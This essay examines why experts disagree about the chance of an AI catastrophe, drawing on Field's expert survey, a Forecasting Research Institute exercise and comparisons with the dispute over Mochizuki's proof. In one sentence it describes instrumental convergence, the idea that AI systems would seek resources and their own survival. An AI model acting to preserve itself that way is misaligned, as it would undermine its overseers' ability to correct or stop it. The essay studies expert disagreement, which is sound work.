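*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites prominent experts whose estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ widely. Yann LeCun puts it at zero, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 percent and Yudkowsky at almost 100 percent. Two studies have tried to explain such gaps, and they suggest different answers about how much missing concepts contribute.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research and what they thought of common arguments and objections. Their answers fell into two clusters, which reflected views of AI as a tool people can control or as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same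 things as means to those goals, such as resources and their own survival. The experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe.

This fits the idea that some experts dismiss the risk because they have never heard the argument. A machine-learning researcher can know a lot about training networks and still be new to this subject, much as Ben knows memory experiments but not statistical theory. If so, it would be a mistake to attribute the researcher's lack of concern to his salary before someone has explained the argument to him.

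But 78 percent of the same experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 79 percent had not heard of instrumental convergence, at least 57 percent must have agreed without knowing the term. Some of them may have known the idea by another name, since asking whether people have heard of a phrase tests their vocabulary as well as their understanding.

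It is also unclear whether learning about AI safety makes people worried or worried people read more about it. A researcher could test this by teaching the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts unfamiliar with them and seeing whether their estimates changed.

An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to this, although it had no control group. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, and it published the results in 2024. The concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Over eight weeks they read, debated and searched for questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics spent an average of about 80 hours on this, and the concerned participants about 31.

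At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent among the concerned and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Yet each could summarise the other's arguments well, so they had more or less passed the restatement test. The institute took this as evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause of their disagreement.

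The size of the gap helps explain why discussion had so little effect. The concerned participants put the odds of a catastrophe at 1 to 4, and the sceptics put them at about 1 to 830. To reach the concerned participants' odds by Bayes' theorem, a sceptic would have needed evidence about 200 times as probable if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The participants didn't expect such strong evidence soon. They estimated that the answer to one of the best questions they found, among those due to be resolved by 2030, would close the gap by about 1 percentage point out of 20.

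The groups' estimates were closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned participants' was 40 percent. They seem to have differed more about how soon and how suddenly AI might cause a disaster than about whether it could.

Conceptual distance may therefore matter much more among experts who have never studied the question than among those who have. But the twenty-two people who agreed to weeks of discussion are not typical, because someone who found the other side's arguments incomprehensible or infuriating would probably have declined.

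### Who studies a theory and who writes against it

The people who know a disputed theory best also tend to agree with it, and its supporters may take this as a sign that understanding leads to agreement. Mochizuki points out that many others have studied his papers in detail. The more knowledgeable experts in Field's study were more concerned about AI. But the same pattern can arise if people inclined to agree with a theory are more likely to study it.

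Suppose 1,000 specialists read the introduction to a long and difficult theory, and 400 find it promising while 600 find it doubtful. Ten percent of the first group and one percent of the second go on to master the theory, and nobody changes their mind. The theory then has 46 experts, and 40 of them, or 87 percent, believe it, compared with 40 percent of the original readers.

A similar process determines who writes critiques. A number theorist who doubts IUT could spend a year finding out exactly where it fails and end up with little more than a negative result about somebody else's work, so most prefer to prove their own theorems. In 2023 the Japanese businessman Nobuo Kawakami tried to change this by offering $1 million to the first mathematician to publish a paper showing a fundamental flaw in the theory.

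People with something at stake are more likely to write a critique. Suppose that 1,000 people understand an argument about AI and reject it, and that 100 of them have a financial interest in its being wrong. If 30 percent of those 100 write a critique, but only 1 percent of the other 900 do, there will be 39 critiques, 30 of them by people with a financial interest. Those people will then make up 77 percent of the critics, although they are only 10 percent of the people who reject the argument.

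These numbers are invented, but they show how a community could honestly conclude that its opponents are mostly biased. All 1,000 people in this example reached the same conclusion, so a vested interest explains why people wrote but need not explain why they disagreed. The same selection can occur among defenders of the argument, because people who have built a career on a warning are more likely to write books about it than people who mildly agree. A community that wants to know what uncommitted readers think has to ask them, for instance by paying people chosen at random to read the argument and respond.

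### Comparing the two disputes

The abc dispute has made more progress in that both sides accept that a proof must follow from its premises and agree on which step to examine. Project LANA could therefore take up the question years after the Kyoto meeting without deciding whether Mochizuki was stubborn or Scholze and Stix were careless. The two sides of the AI dispute disagree about both the step and what would count as support for it, which is closer to what Kuhn meant by incommensurability.

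The LessWrong exchange is a small example of how talk about motives can distract from the subject. Four of the first five comments were about whether Yudkowsky and Soares had been fair to their readers, and only Archimedes's examined their claims about AI. But enfascination had chosen to write about fairness, so the bitter pill may not have distracted anyone else from those claims.

The effect of Mochizuki's remarks about his critics on the abc dispute is even harder to determine. Mathematicians might have stopped engaging because he said they had misunderstood him, but they might equally have stopped because the papers are long, Scholze and Stix's objection convinced them, or nobody could answer their questions. He may also have turned to social explanations because people had stopped engaging. The experiments on perceived bias and conflict are better evidence about cause, since the researchers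 chose which participants would be led to see an opponent as biased.

Both disputes are also well known because they went on so long. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Nick Katz, a colleague who was checking it, kept asking about a passage he could not follow. Wiles at first thought Katz had missed something, but then realised that the passage contained a gap, which he repaired the next year with Richard Taylor. Few people would call this a dispute about who understood whom, because it ended too soon. To learn how often doubts about an opponent's understanding or motives do harm, researchers would have to choose disagreements before knowing how they turn out, record what each side says about the other, and include those that end after a few questions.
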